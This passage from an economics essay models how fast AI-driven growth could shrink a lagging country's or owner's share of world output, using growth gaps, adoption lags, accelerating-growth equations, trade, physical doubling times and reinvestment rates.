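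Regulation could widen the growth gap between countries, an effect that world forecasts obscure. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rules could prevent explosive growth only if countries coordinated them and kept them in place for a long time. Strict rules in a few countries would leave fast growth possible elsewhere, and the cautious countries would lose share of world output.

Machines could differ in quality as well. In the simple model at the start, two economies that both reinvest 30% of output would have a growth gap of 20 points if each of the leader's machines could build two thirds of a machine more per year than each of the laggard's. A large difference in how much they reinvest would have the same effect. But a laggard with something to sell could buy the leader's machines, or foreign owners could build them in the laggard's economy, and its growth would speed up. A difference in quality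 would produce a lasting gap only if something kept the better machines out, such as export controls, a shortage of electricity or a leader that preferred to use all its machines at home.

Economists who study the AI of the near future find far smaller differences between countries. Cunningham cites a 2025 OECD estimate that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50% less in several other G7 countries. The largest gap on these figures is about 0.65 points. At that pace, a loss like China's would take roughly 360 years. Cunningham also summarises a 2025 study for the International Monetary Fund, which found that Luxembourg could gain more than four times as much from AI as Romania, though Luxembourg's gain would be only 2% over five years.

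### Growth so far

The measured effects of AI on growth are also small next to 20 points. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, about a fifteenth of that gap. The 1.3% figure doesn't rule out Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, though the Council thought it seemed to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect, including his. A new data centre counts as output in the year a firm builds it, even if it never makes anyone more productive, and the Council notes that this figure comes before any gains in productivity.

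The Council also compared growth in the countries of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, with growth in the G7. Between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, the Pax Silica countries grew at an average of 2.5% a year and the G7 at 1.1%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is close to the gap that China and India faced in the nineteenth century. But it is weak evidence about AI, because the two groups overlap (the United States and Japan belong to both) and their members differ in many other ways. The Council describes growth potential as accelerating in the United States and growth as slowing in Europe and China, and it traces these trends to causes that predate AI.

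The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12%, according to work on the GATE model that Cunningham quotes. Those economies were catching up, using technology that already existed elsewhere. A leader that outgrew the rest of the world by 20 percentage points would have to grow much faster than those economies did at their peak, while still inventing the technology it relied on.

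### Which gap to use

To convert the high forecasts into growth gaps, we can assume that the laggard keeps growing at 3% while everyone else reaches the forecast rate.

| Source | Assumption | Annual growth | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | Progress everywhere as rapid as in computer chips | 13% by 2040 | 10 points |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task | 18% | 15 points |
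| GATE, in Cunningham | AI automates most tasks within two decades | 30% by 2035 | 27 points |
| Hanson | Machines can fill every job, and the price of computing halves every two years | 57% | 54 points |

If these gaps lasted, a loss like China's would take about 25, 17, 10 and 6 years, respectively. A gap of 20 points is in the middle of the table, and 50 points is close to Hanson's result. No steady-growth model in the table comes near 100 points. A gap that large fits the models of accelerating growth, in which it would keep widening rather than stay at 100 points for years.

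A gap of twenty percentage points is the most defensible of the three, but even that is a strong assumption. It exceeds the entire growth rate that Korinek and Suh expect from a fully automated economy, and it would also mean that the slower economy gains almost nothing from the same machines for more than a decade.

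## Allowing for the time technology takes to spread

Railways, telephones and computers eventually reached poor countries, so it is more realistic to assume that the laggard gets the same boost to growth as the leader, but later, than to assume a permanent growth gap. This delay is called the adoption lag, the time between when the leader uses a technology productively and when the laggard uses it just as intensively. If the growth gap closes when the laggard adopts the technology, the laggard's share of output can fall only so far, depending on how much the leader grows before then.

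### How much share a delay costs

Suppose the leader's growth jumps to g a year while the laggard keeps growing at h. After D years the laggard adopts the same technology and starts growing at g as well. At any later time t, the two economies have grown by these factors:

leader: (1 + g)^t

laggard: (1 + h)^D × (1 + g)^(t − D)

When we divide the first by the second, the years in which both grow at g cancel out:

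relative growth factor = ((1 + g)/(1 + h))^D

The laggard's share falls for D years and then stays where it is. Taking logarithms gives:

ln(relative growth factor) = D × compounding gap

This is the earlier formula for the rescaled time, with the lag in place of the time. The rescaled times are therefore also the lags that would cause a country the same loss. Fast growth in the AI era would repeat China's loss only if the compounding gap multiplied by the lag equaled 2.34, the product of 1.8% a year and 130 years.

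For example, a laggard might start with China's 1820 share of 32.9% and grow at 3% a year until it adopts the technology. If the leader grows at 18%, the rate Korinek and Suh expect from a fully automated economy, and the laggard is ten years behind, the relative growth factor is (1.18/1.03)^10, or 3.9, and the laggard's share falls to 11.2%. If the leader doubles its output every year but the laggard is only four months behind, the factor is (2/1.03)^(1/3), or 1.25, and the share falls to 28.2%. The leader grows more than five times as fast in the second case, but the laggard loses only 4.7 percentage points, compared with 21.7 in the first.

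| Leader's annual growth | Share after a 4-month lag | After a 1-year lag | After a 5-year lag | After a 10-year lag | Lag needed for China's full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 31.9% | 30.0% | 19.9% | 11.2% | 17 years |
| 30% | 31.2% | 28.0% | 13.3% | 4.6% | 10 years |
| 57% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 5.6 years |
| 100% | 28.2% | 20.2% | 1.7% | under 0.1% | 3.5 years |

A country that lagged by a few months would lose little of its share of output, even at 100% growth. A six-month lag would produce a loss as large as China's in the Great Divergence only if the leader's economy doubled every seven or eight weeks.

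The formula assumes that the laggard repeats the leader's growth and never exceeds it. If the laggard later caught up partway, it would outgrow the leader for a while and win back some of the share it had lost. At 18% growth, moving from ten years behind to five would raise its share from about 11% to 20%.

### How long delays have been

The best historical evidence on lags comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which covers 25 technologies, from mechanised spinning to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. When a technology's use relative to the size of a country's economy is plotted over time, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, with nearly the same shape in every country. The curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country uses less of it.

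This common shape let them estimate when a technology arrived, even where records begin later. If two countries are otherwise identical, the one whose curve is flattening faster must have adopted the technology more recently. The method works only where the data include the part of the curve that bends. They excluded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

On average, a technology took 42 years from its invention to reach a country. The average was 130 years for spindles and six for the internet. Western countries also waited for new technologies, so the delay that matters for shares of output is how much longer other countries waited. Comin and Mestieri put this extra wait at 42.5 years for a technology invented in 1820. Their trend lines imply it had shrunk to about three years for one invented in 1983, the date they give for the internet.

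One of their simulations can be used to check the delay formula. It held delays at their 1820 levels while growth at the technological frontier rose from 0.2% to 2% a year. By 2000, the simulated income gap between the West and the rest had widened by a factor of 2.1. The formula gives (1.02/1.002)^42.5, which is also 2.1.

A factor of 2.1 is far below China's 10.4. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for income per head in all non-Western countries and the second is for China's total output. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the late arrival of technology alone would not have caused a loss like China's.

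The other cause Comin and Mestieri measured is how much countries use a technology once they have it. Non-Western countries used the average technology at 47% of the Western level, and this gap widened even as technologies arrived sooner. On their trend line, non-Western use falls from about 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about a quarter for one invented in 1983. But the trend explains only about a tenth of the variation, and some recent technologies don't fit it well. Across all the countries in the sample, average use was 55% of the Western level for personal computers and 27% for cars.

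In their main simulation, differences in when technologies arrived and how intensively countries used them account for about three quarters of the widening in the income gap since 1820. Late arrival explains roughly half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter delays narrowed the income gap, but differences in intensity of use widened it by more. If the gap in intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial size, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

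Comin and Mestieri don't know why the intensity gap widened. They checked whether later technologies needed more capital or produced goods that were harder to trade, and found no clear pattern. Differences between countries don't easily explain it either, because geography hasn't changed and the quality of institutions has converged over the past two hundred years. Without a known cause, it is hard to say whether the gap would be wide or narrow for AI.

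### Access to AI and productive use of it

AI models reach poor countries quickly, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use one. Rafael Latham-Proença makes grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to speed up growth in poorer countries. In its post *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), he describes a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency, but he doubts that such use adds much to output. Even this simple use is less common in poor countries, according to an IMF analysis he cites of activity on Windows computers.

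Access to a model affects a country's growth only when firms use it to produce more. A farm needs machines that can act on the model's advice, and a factory may need new equipment and a different division of work. Smartphones are cheap and need no such changes to be useful, but they still took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Measuring how soon people can open a chatbot would therefore understate the adoption lag.

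Coefficient Giving's post gives four reasons to expect poor countries to automate production later:

- Rich economies depend more on cognitive work, such as banking, law and software, which AI will probably automate before physical work. Farming and mining make up much more of the economy in a country such as Mali.
- Machines that do physical work are expensive. Poor countries have less money to buy them and pay higher interest when they borrow, and a boom in rich countries could draw capital away and raise those interest rates further.
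- Low wages make automation less profitable.
- Machines depend on reliable electricity, internet connections, data and managers who can reorganise a firm. China already has many robots making cars, so it can add better ones easily, whereas Zambia has no car factories to put them in.

The effect of wages is the easiest to calculate. In the post's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the firm saves $15,000 a year. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the firm would lose $48,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall from $50,000 to $2,000. It would have fallen below $65,000, making the robot worth buying in Seattle, about a year before it reached $50,000. Lilongwe would therefore lag Seattle by about 15 years.

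The technical note for the post, by Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns this reasoning into a general formula:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is based on the cost of using a machine divided by the cost of a worker doing the same task. It is how many times higher this ratio is in the poorer country than at the frontier. It reflects interest rates, tariffs and unreliable power as well as wages. Comparing wages alone can exaggerate it. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also handles fewer accounts a year, so the cost per account differs by much less than thirty to one. With a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

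### A model of delayed automation

Latham-Proença uses that lag in a model of how automation would spread. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. As machines get cheaper, they take over a few easy tasks first, then the many moderately difficult ones, and finally the hardest. The fraction of tasks done by machines therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later.

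He then converts automation into growth. If u is the fraction of today's human tasks that machines have taken over, growth at the frontier is given by:

growth + 5% = (2% + 5%)^(1 − u) × (18% + 5%)^u

The 5% is the rate at which machines wear out. Growth starts at 2%, reaches 7.7% when machines do half the tasks, and ends at Korinek and Suh's 18% when they do all of them. He derives the S-shaped curve from falling costs, but the link between automation and growth is only a convenient way to connect the 2% and 18% rates.

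In the central scenario, full automation at the frontier takes 15 years. He expects software and research to change within a few years, and allows about another decade for power stations, factories, logistics and regulation. Developing countries receive the full boost in year 25. By then their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag, though it would still have grown a great deal from today's level.

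We can convert this into a loss of share using the post's figures for the low- and middle-income countries outside China. These countries have 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200, which comes to about $23 trillion, or about 21% of the world total of about $110 trillion. The table assumes that all other countries are at the frontier and that the two groups would otherwise grow at the same rate.

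| Years since automation began at the frontier | Frontier growth | Developing countries' income without a lag, divided by income with one | Their share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.0 | 21% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.04 | 20% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 1.4 | 16% |
| 15 | 18% | 2.7 | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 4.4 | 6% |
| 25 | 18% | 5.0 | 5% |

The final factor of about five is a little larger than India's relative growth factor between 1820 and 1950, and about half of China's. The loss takes 25 years, though the lag is only ten, because frontier growth rises gradually to 18%. More than half of the fall in share happens between years 10 and 20.

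The factor of five is also slightly too high if 18% is an annual rate. Latham-Proença multiplies the 16 percentage points of extra growth by ten years and raises e to the power of 1.6, which treats the growth rates as continuously compounded. With annual rates, the factor is (1.18/1.02)^10, or about 4.3.

The other assumptions matter more. With a five-year lag the factor would be 2.2, and with a 20-year lag it would eventually reach about 25. If automation stopped after machines had taken over half of today's human tasks, the factor would be only 1.8. He calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet", but argues that even a modest delay produces a large gap when the frontier is growing fast.

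The ten-year lag is partly a judgement. Latham-Proença takes six to eight years from Comin and Mestieri's arrival estimates for the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, and adds a few years for less intensive use. The six to eight years are the gap between the fastest and slowest tenths of countries. The average gap between Western and other countries was smaller, about three years on the trend lines. A typical developing country might therefore get the technology sooner than he assumes, but the allowance for less intensive use could easily be too small. He also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

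The cost formula also limits how long the lag can be when automation is very fast. If machine costs fell twice as fast, the frontier would automate in half the time, but the poorer countries' lag would also halve, from ten years to five. The final factor would then be 2.2 instead of 5. Faster progress would therefore reduce the loss, unless it also raised growth after full automation.

With 100% growth and a tenfold cost disadvantage, a country would lag by about three and a half years if machine costs halved about once a year, which is long enough to suffer China's full loss. If costs halved every month, the country would lag by less than four months and lose only a few percentage points.

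### Countries that never catch up

The delay formula assumes that the laggard eventually automates as fully as the leader. Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to this in comments on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post. He argued that many followers in the past never fully caught up. Large parts of the world still lack full access to electricity or effective use of computers, two generations after other places had them. The few countries that caught up used low wages to enter export industries and reinvested what they earned. AI could close that route by automating the low-wage work.

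The evidence on intensity of use supports Andersen. A country may get the internet only a few years late and still use it half as much for decades. Latham-Proença accepts that a permanent shortfall differs from a delay and that a longer lag can't reproduce it exactly. In the post, he concedes that assuming every country will reach the same level of automation is probably too optimistic. He kept the assumption for simplicity and notes that dropping it would widen the gap.

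His model can be used to estimate how much larger. Suppose machines eventually take over all human tasks at the frontier but only three quarters of them in poorer countries. Growth then settles at 18% at the frontier and 12.1% in the poorer countries, so the ratio between their incomes keeps doubling about every 12 years after the initial delay ends. At that gap, a relative loss as large as China's would take about 40 years, in addition to what the poorer countries lost during the delay. An incomplete transition can therefore eventually cause a larger relative loss than a late one, though the model doesn't establish that a country could stay three quarters automated for so long.

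### Whether AI would shorten the lag

AI could remove some of the obstacles that delayed earlier technologies. A Nigerian firm that can't find enough chemical engineers to run a chemical plant might use an AI model instead. High returns would also give firms a strong reason to adopt quickly. Latham-Proença thinks these returns would help where weak incentives are the problem, but might do little where countries lack electricity or foreign currency, or where richer buyers outbid them for a limited supply of machines.

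Davidson makes a broader case for rapid spread in his Forethought essay. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has already built on training techniques that American companies developed. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its output and train their own models on it. Once a robot is on sale abroad, a competitor can buy one and take it apart.

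His other argument is that the leader would need foreign factories and workers. Even if the United States had far better AI than anyone else, most of the world's factories and workers would still be in other countries, and American companies could earn a great deal by selling AI services to them. Workers in Germany might follow an American system's instructions for building robots with their existing machines, and those robots could then build more robots there. The output would count as German even if much of the profit went to American companies, so Germany's share of world output could fall less than its share of world income.

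To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. That would reduce American output in the short run, and customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Davidson thinks such a policy would take a large, coordinated effort. He considers it more plausible that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. The adoption lag could then be short for Germany and long for a country under the controls. He says he is most uncertain about this part of his argument.

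There is also a strong argument that copying would be too slow. If AI made research in the leading country a hundred times faster, while engineers elsewhere still needed a year to take apart a product and make their own version, that version would be obsolete before it went on sale. Secrets might also be easier to keep, because if AI systems did the research, fewer people would know enough to leak it or take it to a competitor.

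This argument is much weaker if the laggard has good AI too. It might rent the leader's systems or build slightly worse ones. Its engineers could then use AI to copy products faster, and they would have a finished product to study, which the original inventors didn't. Being a few months behind in AI could still matter a great deal if AI were improving very quickly, but the laggard could recover if progress slowed before the leader had built most of its new factories.

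Suppose the laggard that starts with 32.9% of world output is now ten years behind the leading economy, whose growth then rises from about 2% to 18% a year. If copying stays as slow as it is now, the lag remains ten years and the laggard's share falls to 11%. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, the lag shrinks to a little over a year and the share falls only to 29%.

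## Allowing for growth gaps that widen, narrow or end

The rescaled times assume that a growth gap stays the same until the laggard has lost its share, and the delay formula assumes that the gap closes all at once. A real gap would probably change from year to year. The calculation can allow for this by adding up the compounding gaps of the individual years:

ln(relative growth factor) = compounding gap in year 1 + compounding gap in year 2 + …

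China's loss corresponds to a sum of about 2.3, and any series of gaps with that total has the same effect.

Suppose the leader grows at 50% a year for three years while the laggard doesn't grow, and then both grow at the same rate. Each of the three years adds 0.405, for a total of 1.22, a little over half of China's total. A laggard that began with 33% of output ends up with about 13%. For its share to fall to 5%, the gap would have to last about two and a half years longer.

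The order of the growth rates doesn't affect the final shares. If the leader's growth rises from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%, its output multiplies by 3.3 in four years, just as it would if the same rates came in reverse. The same laggard ends with 13% of output either way. But after two years it still has 27% if the leader's growth is rising and only 16% if it is falling, so the laggard spends less time at a high share when the leader's fastest growth comes first.

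A gap that keeps narrowing may never add up to China's loss, however long it lasts. If the leader doubles its output in the first year and the compounding gap halves every year after that, the sum of the gaps approaches but never exceeds 1.39, and the laggard's share settles at about 11%. At this rate of narrowing, the leader would have to grow by more than 220% in the first year to cause a loss as large as China's.

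### Growth that rises with output

A gap can also widen by itself. If growth speeds up as output rises, as Davidson expects, a larger economy will grow faster than a smaller one even with the same technology. In his Forethought essay he describes this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

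Take two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/300. The larger starts at 60/300, or 20% growth, and the smaller at 40/300, or 13%. (These are continuous rates.)

| Years passed | Larger economy's output | Smaller economy's output | Larger economy's growth rate | Smaller economy's growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20% | 13% | 60% |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 33% | 18% | 65% |
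| 3 | 150 | 67 | 50% | 22% | 69% |
| 4 | 300 | 86 | 100% | 29% | 78% |
| 4.5 | 600 | 100 | 200% | 33% | 86% |
| 4.9 | 3,000 | 115 | 1,000% | 38% | 96% |

The shares change very little at first. The summed gap reaches half of China's total after about 4.3 years and all of it after about 4.8, so the second half takes less than six months. Accelerating growth is the only case in which a large loss could happen in months, and even then it would follow several years of much slower change.

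The smaller economy's output reaches 60 after two and a half years, and from then on it repeats the larger one's path two and a half years behind. Their shares still diverge because, by the delay formula, the same lag reduces the smaller economy's share more as growth gets faster. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson gives a slower example with the same starting ratio. A country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large, which gives it more than 99% of their combined output.

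### Why the equation fails before its end point

Under the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite after exactly five years. Its first doubling takes two and a half years, the next takes 15 months and the one after that seven and a half months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into five years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build better ones, Ord (2026) suggests that people who use such equations probably expect them to stop matching reality before they reach infinity. An equation could still be a good description until then, and because growth is so fast near the end, it might hold for only a short time but over an enormous range of output.

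Ord also points out that such growth requires the time for one round of the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least some fixed time, growth can keep accelerating but output stays finite at every date. Ord is writing about AI research, but his condition looks even harder to meet for a whole economy, where one round means building a factory and then using what it makes to build the next.

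Growth can accelerate without becoming infinite at a fixed date. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of output instead of output itself. We can apply both rules to the economies of 60 and 40, starting from the same growth rates of 20% and 13%. The smaller economy suffers a relative loss as large as China's after 4.8 years under Davidson's equation and after about 12 years under the logarithmic rule. If neither growth rate changed, it would take 35 years. All three cases look identical at the start, so we couldn't tell which of these times to expect even from a perfect measurement of the first year's gap.

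### Trade, foreign suppliers and unclaimed resources

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it had to supply everything it needs to grow. Countries that trade can draw on each other's output, so he argues that the equation should be applied to the whole trading bloc. If the economies of 60 and 40 trade freely, both grow at 33%, the rate for an economy of 100, and their shares stay at 60% and 40%.

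A country with less than half of world output therefore loses share if it cuts itself off while the rest of the world keeps trading. Suppose the country's output is 25 and the rest of the world's is 75. At the same value of k, the country starts at 8% growth and the others at 25%, and its share falls from 25% to 10% in three years. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so it couldn't outgrow everyone else on its own unless its share first rose above half.

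Davidson doubts that it could get there by making good deals with individual countries. A country that would shrink towards nothing without trade is in a poor position to demand better terms, and a deal that leaves everyone's share unchanged would seem natural and fair. He adds that the United States hasn't gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

A country with more than half of output can gain share by leaving, but its own growth slows. In the example, the larger economy's growth falls from 33% to 20%, and its share rises only because the smaller economy's growth falls further, to 13%. To choose this, the larger economy's government would have to care more about its share than about its own output, at least for a while.

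A bloc of countries could also act together. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, according to the Forethought essay. But if 51 out of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

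Even a country with most of the world's output depends on foreign suppliers. No country makes advanced computer chips entirely by itself, for example, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that an equal fall in output everywhere would leave the shares unchanged, but by his own equation, cutting both economies to a third of their size also cuts both growth rates to a third. The larger one would then need almost 15 years, instead of 4.9, to reach a 96% share. The damage might also be unequal. If the larger economy fell to a third of its size and the smaller only to a half, both would have an output of 20 and the lead would be gone.

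Davidson thinks a leader would more likely decouple gradually, so that its output would keep growing, but more slowly than with trade. If output were doubling every year by then, this sacrifice could be over quickly. The leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading, which he considers the most serious obstacle.

A leader that met all these conditions could still lose its position once it reached the limits of technology, because it would stop growing and the other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output would keep control of them after losing its technological lead. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much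 more than 60% of the resources. If it couldn't, claiming them would only make an existing lead permanent.

### How fast factories and power stations can double

How far growth could accelerate depends on how quickly machines, factories and power stations can reproduce themselves. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated that an economy could double about once a year if robots and AI did all the work, nobody invented anything else, and all output went into building more capacity. He calculated this from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and from how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

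His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years with plants running around the clock and allowances for the cost of robots, poorer mineral deposits and construction time. This rises to about 2.2 years if people consume a good part of the output. The series cites a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Rose Hadshar as similar. A later part allows production methods to change, for example by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and the central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

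Binder's doubling times can cap the growth rates in Davidson's equation. Suppose the larger economy accelerates as before until its output doubles as fast as physically possible, then keeps growing at that rate. The smaller economy reaches the same growth rate two and a half years later, and after that the shares stop changing.

| Fastest possible doubling time | Larger economy's final share |
|---|---|
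| 2.2 years | 69% |
| 1.2 years | 81% |
| 8 months | 93% |
| 4 months | 99% |

An economy that starts with 60% of output could therefore end up with anything from two thirds to nearly all of it, depending on a physical speed that nobody has observed. The smaller economy would suffer a relative loss as large as China's only if output doubled in less than eight months, which is faster than Binder thinks possible with present production methods.

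These speeds also take years to reach, because today's economies make too few of the goods that produce other goods. In the second part, *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows the change industry by industry while holding consumption at its present level. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity takes much longer, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. If plants keep running their present hours, power supply doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 years and reaches eight times its starting level after 7.7 years.

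Binder uses power supply as a rough measure of the size of the economy. If the rest of the world grew along that path while a laggard with a third of output stood still, the laggard's share would fall as far as China's did in a little over eight years. If the rest of the world grew at its final rate from the start, the same fall would take between four and five years.

The slow start also reduces the value of being first. Binder remarks that a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles every year. But power supply doesn't double in the first four years of the build-up, so a country with a two-year head start would then have less than twice the power supply of a country following the same path.

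The estimates depend on automating all physical and mental work. They could also miss a bottleneck inside one of the broad industries in the tables. In a comment on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the original version of the first part, a reader argued that advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied the problem in detail.

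### When the leader slows down first

The faster growth is, the sooner it reaches physical limits. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, point out that the time until an energy source runs out is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, which would bring limits that now seem thousands of years away to within decades. At the growth rates considered here, the limits would be closer still. If energy use started at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and doubled every year, it would equal all of that sunlight in little more than 12 years.

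This limit is too distant to prevent a loss of share, since China's loss takes 3.4 doublings and there is room for 12 before the limit. But it could help to reverse the loss afterwards. If the leader has stopped growing and the laggard hasn't, the compounding gap is negative, and each year reduces the sum of the yearly gaps.

Suppose the leader grows at 50% a year for six years while the laggard, which starts with a third of output, stands still. The laggard's share falls to 4%. The leader then reaches its limit and stops growing, and the laggard begins to grow at 50% a year. Six years later, the laggard has a third of output again. Its share was below a tenth for less than five years, whereas China's share was already below a tenth in 1913 and had halved by 1950.

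The laggard can fully recover its share only if it has as much room to grow, relative to its starting size, as the leader had. If energy or land sets the limit, final shares will depend on how much of it each country controls, regardless of which grew first. A leader that had claimed unowned resources while it was ahead would have a much higher limit than the others.

### Falling prices and measured shares

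A country that produces far more of something usually has to sell it for less, so its share of world output can depend heavily on which prices we use. A share at constant prices values every year's output at one chosen year's prices, so it follows physical quantities. A share at current prices values each year's output at that year's prices.

Suppose one country makes only machines, another makes only food, and each produces 100 units at a price of 1. The first country then increases its output tenfold while the second country's output stays the same. At constant prices, the machine producer now accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100 in total output, or 91%. At current prices, its share depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, which here measures how readily buyers switch from food to machines as machines get cheaper.

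| Elasticity of substitution | Price of a machine relative to food | Machine producer's share at current prices |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.00 | 91% |
| 2.6 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 9% |

In the third row, the fall in price cancels the rise in output, so the share at current prices doesn't change. In the last row, the country that increased its output tenfold has lost most of its share.

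The elasticity of 2.6 comes from Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), *The World Income Distribution*. They argue that falling prices slow the leader's growth as well as changing measured shares. When a country builds up capital faster than others, it exports more of its particular products and their prices fall. Its investments then earn less, so it invests less. Other countries' products become relatively scarce, and those countries' investments earn more. In the model, even a small amount of trade makes all countries grow at the same rate in the long run, and differences in saving or technology affect only how rich each country is relative to the others.

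They tested this on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. Growth at first appeared unrelated to the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. But better products can raise both growth and export prices, which would hide the effect. They therefore looked at the part of growth that came from countries starting out poor for their levels of education and health, and so building up capital quickly. Each percentage point of such growth was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points a year in the terms of trade. They urge caution because there were few countries and such comparisons are hard to interpret.

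If the elasticity is 2.6 and the leader's whole output falls in price, the compounding gap at current prices is 62% of the gap in physical output. China's loss would then take about 21 years instead of 12.8 at a 20-point gap, and 5.5 years instead of 3.4 at a 100-point gap.

The slowing effect on investment is probably too weak to matter much over such short periods. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, at ordinary growth rates, a country closes only about 1% of the gap to its long-run position relative to others each year. This rate rises with world growth, but their formula still gives only about 7% when the world grows 50% a year. A leader could also avoid the effect by inventing new products instead of making more of the old ones, and AI might make such invention easier. The effect also disappears in a country that doesn't trade, so a leader that cut itself off to outgrow the world would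 escape the fall in its export prices.

Prices can also move against the laggard, if machines make its exports abundant rather than the leader's. In the model described in the IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020), developing countries specialise in work that needs unskilled labour. If robots replace that labour, the goods those countries sell become cheaper, and the loss can be permanent. Investment also moves to rich countries to pay for robots there, so output in the developing country falls for a time.

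Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he expects an industrial explosion to greatly change the prices that a conversion would rely on. Maddison's historical figures also use constant prices, so China's loss should be compared with a share at constant prices. Physical output is also the better guide to military strength, because it determines how many weapons a country can build. The share at current prices measures what a country can buy from others. In the example with an elasticity of 1, the food producer keeps half of world income while making a tenth as much as its rival, but it can use that income to buy machines only as long as its rival is willing to sell them.

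## Applying the calculation to owners instead of countries

The same calculation works for people, firms or states that own AI systems. Suppose they all have equally good AI that does what its owner wants. Their shares of total wealth will still move apart if some owners spend most of what their machines earn while others use it to buy more machines. For example, a firm can pay out its profits or build another data centre, and a state that owns automated factories can spend the proceeds on pensions or on more factories.

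Late and limited use of technology explains much of the historical gap in growth between countries. For owners, the gap comes from differences in the reinvestment rate, which is the share of an owner's income that goes into acquiring additional productive capital.

### The reinvestment rule

An owner with wealth W who earns a return r has an income of r × W a year. Reinvesting a fraction q of that income adds q × r × W to the owner's wealth. For an owner with no wages or other income, therefore:

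growth rate of wealth = rate of return × reinvestment rate

Suppose two groups of owners both earn a 50% annual return on their wealth. The first holds 67% of all wealth and reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 45% a year. The second holds 33% and reinvests 40%, so its wealth grows by 20% a year. The compounding gap is ln(1.45/1.20), or 0.189. For the second group's share to fall from 33% to 5%, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's must rise by a factor of 9.4, whose natural logarithm is 2.24. At a gap of 0.189 a year, this takes just under 12 years.

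| Years passed | First group's wealth | Second group's wealth | First group's yearly spending | Second group's yearly spending | Second group's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33 | 3 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 296 | 68 | 15 | 21 | 19% |
| 8 | 1,309 | 142 | 65 | 43 | 10% |
| 12 | 5,788 | 294 | 289 | 88 | 5% |

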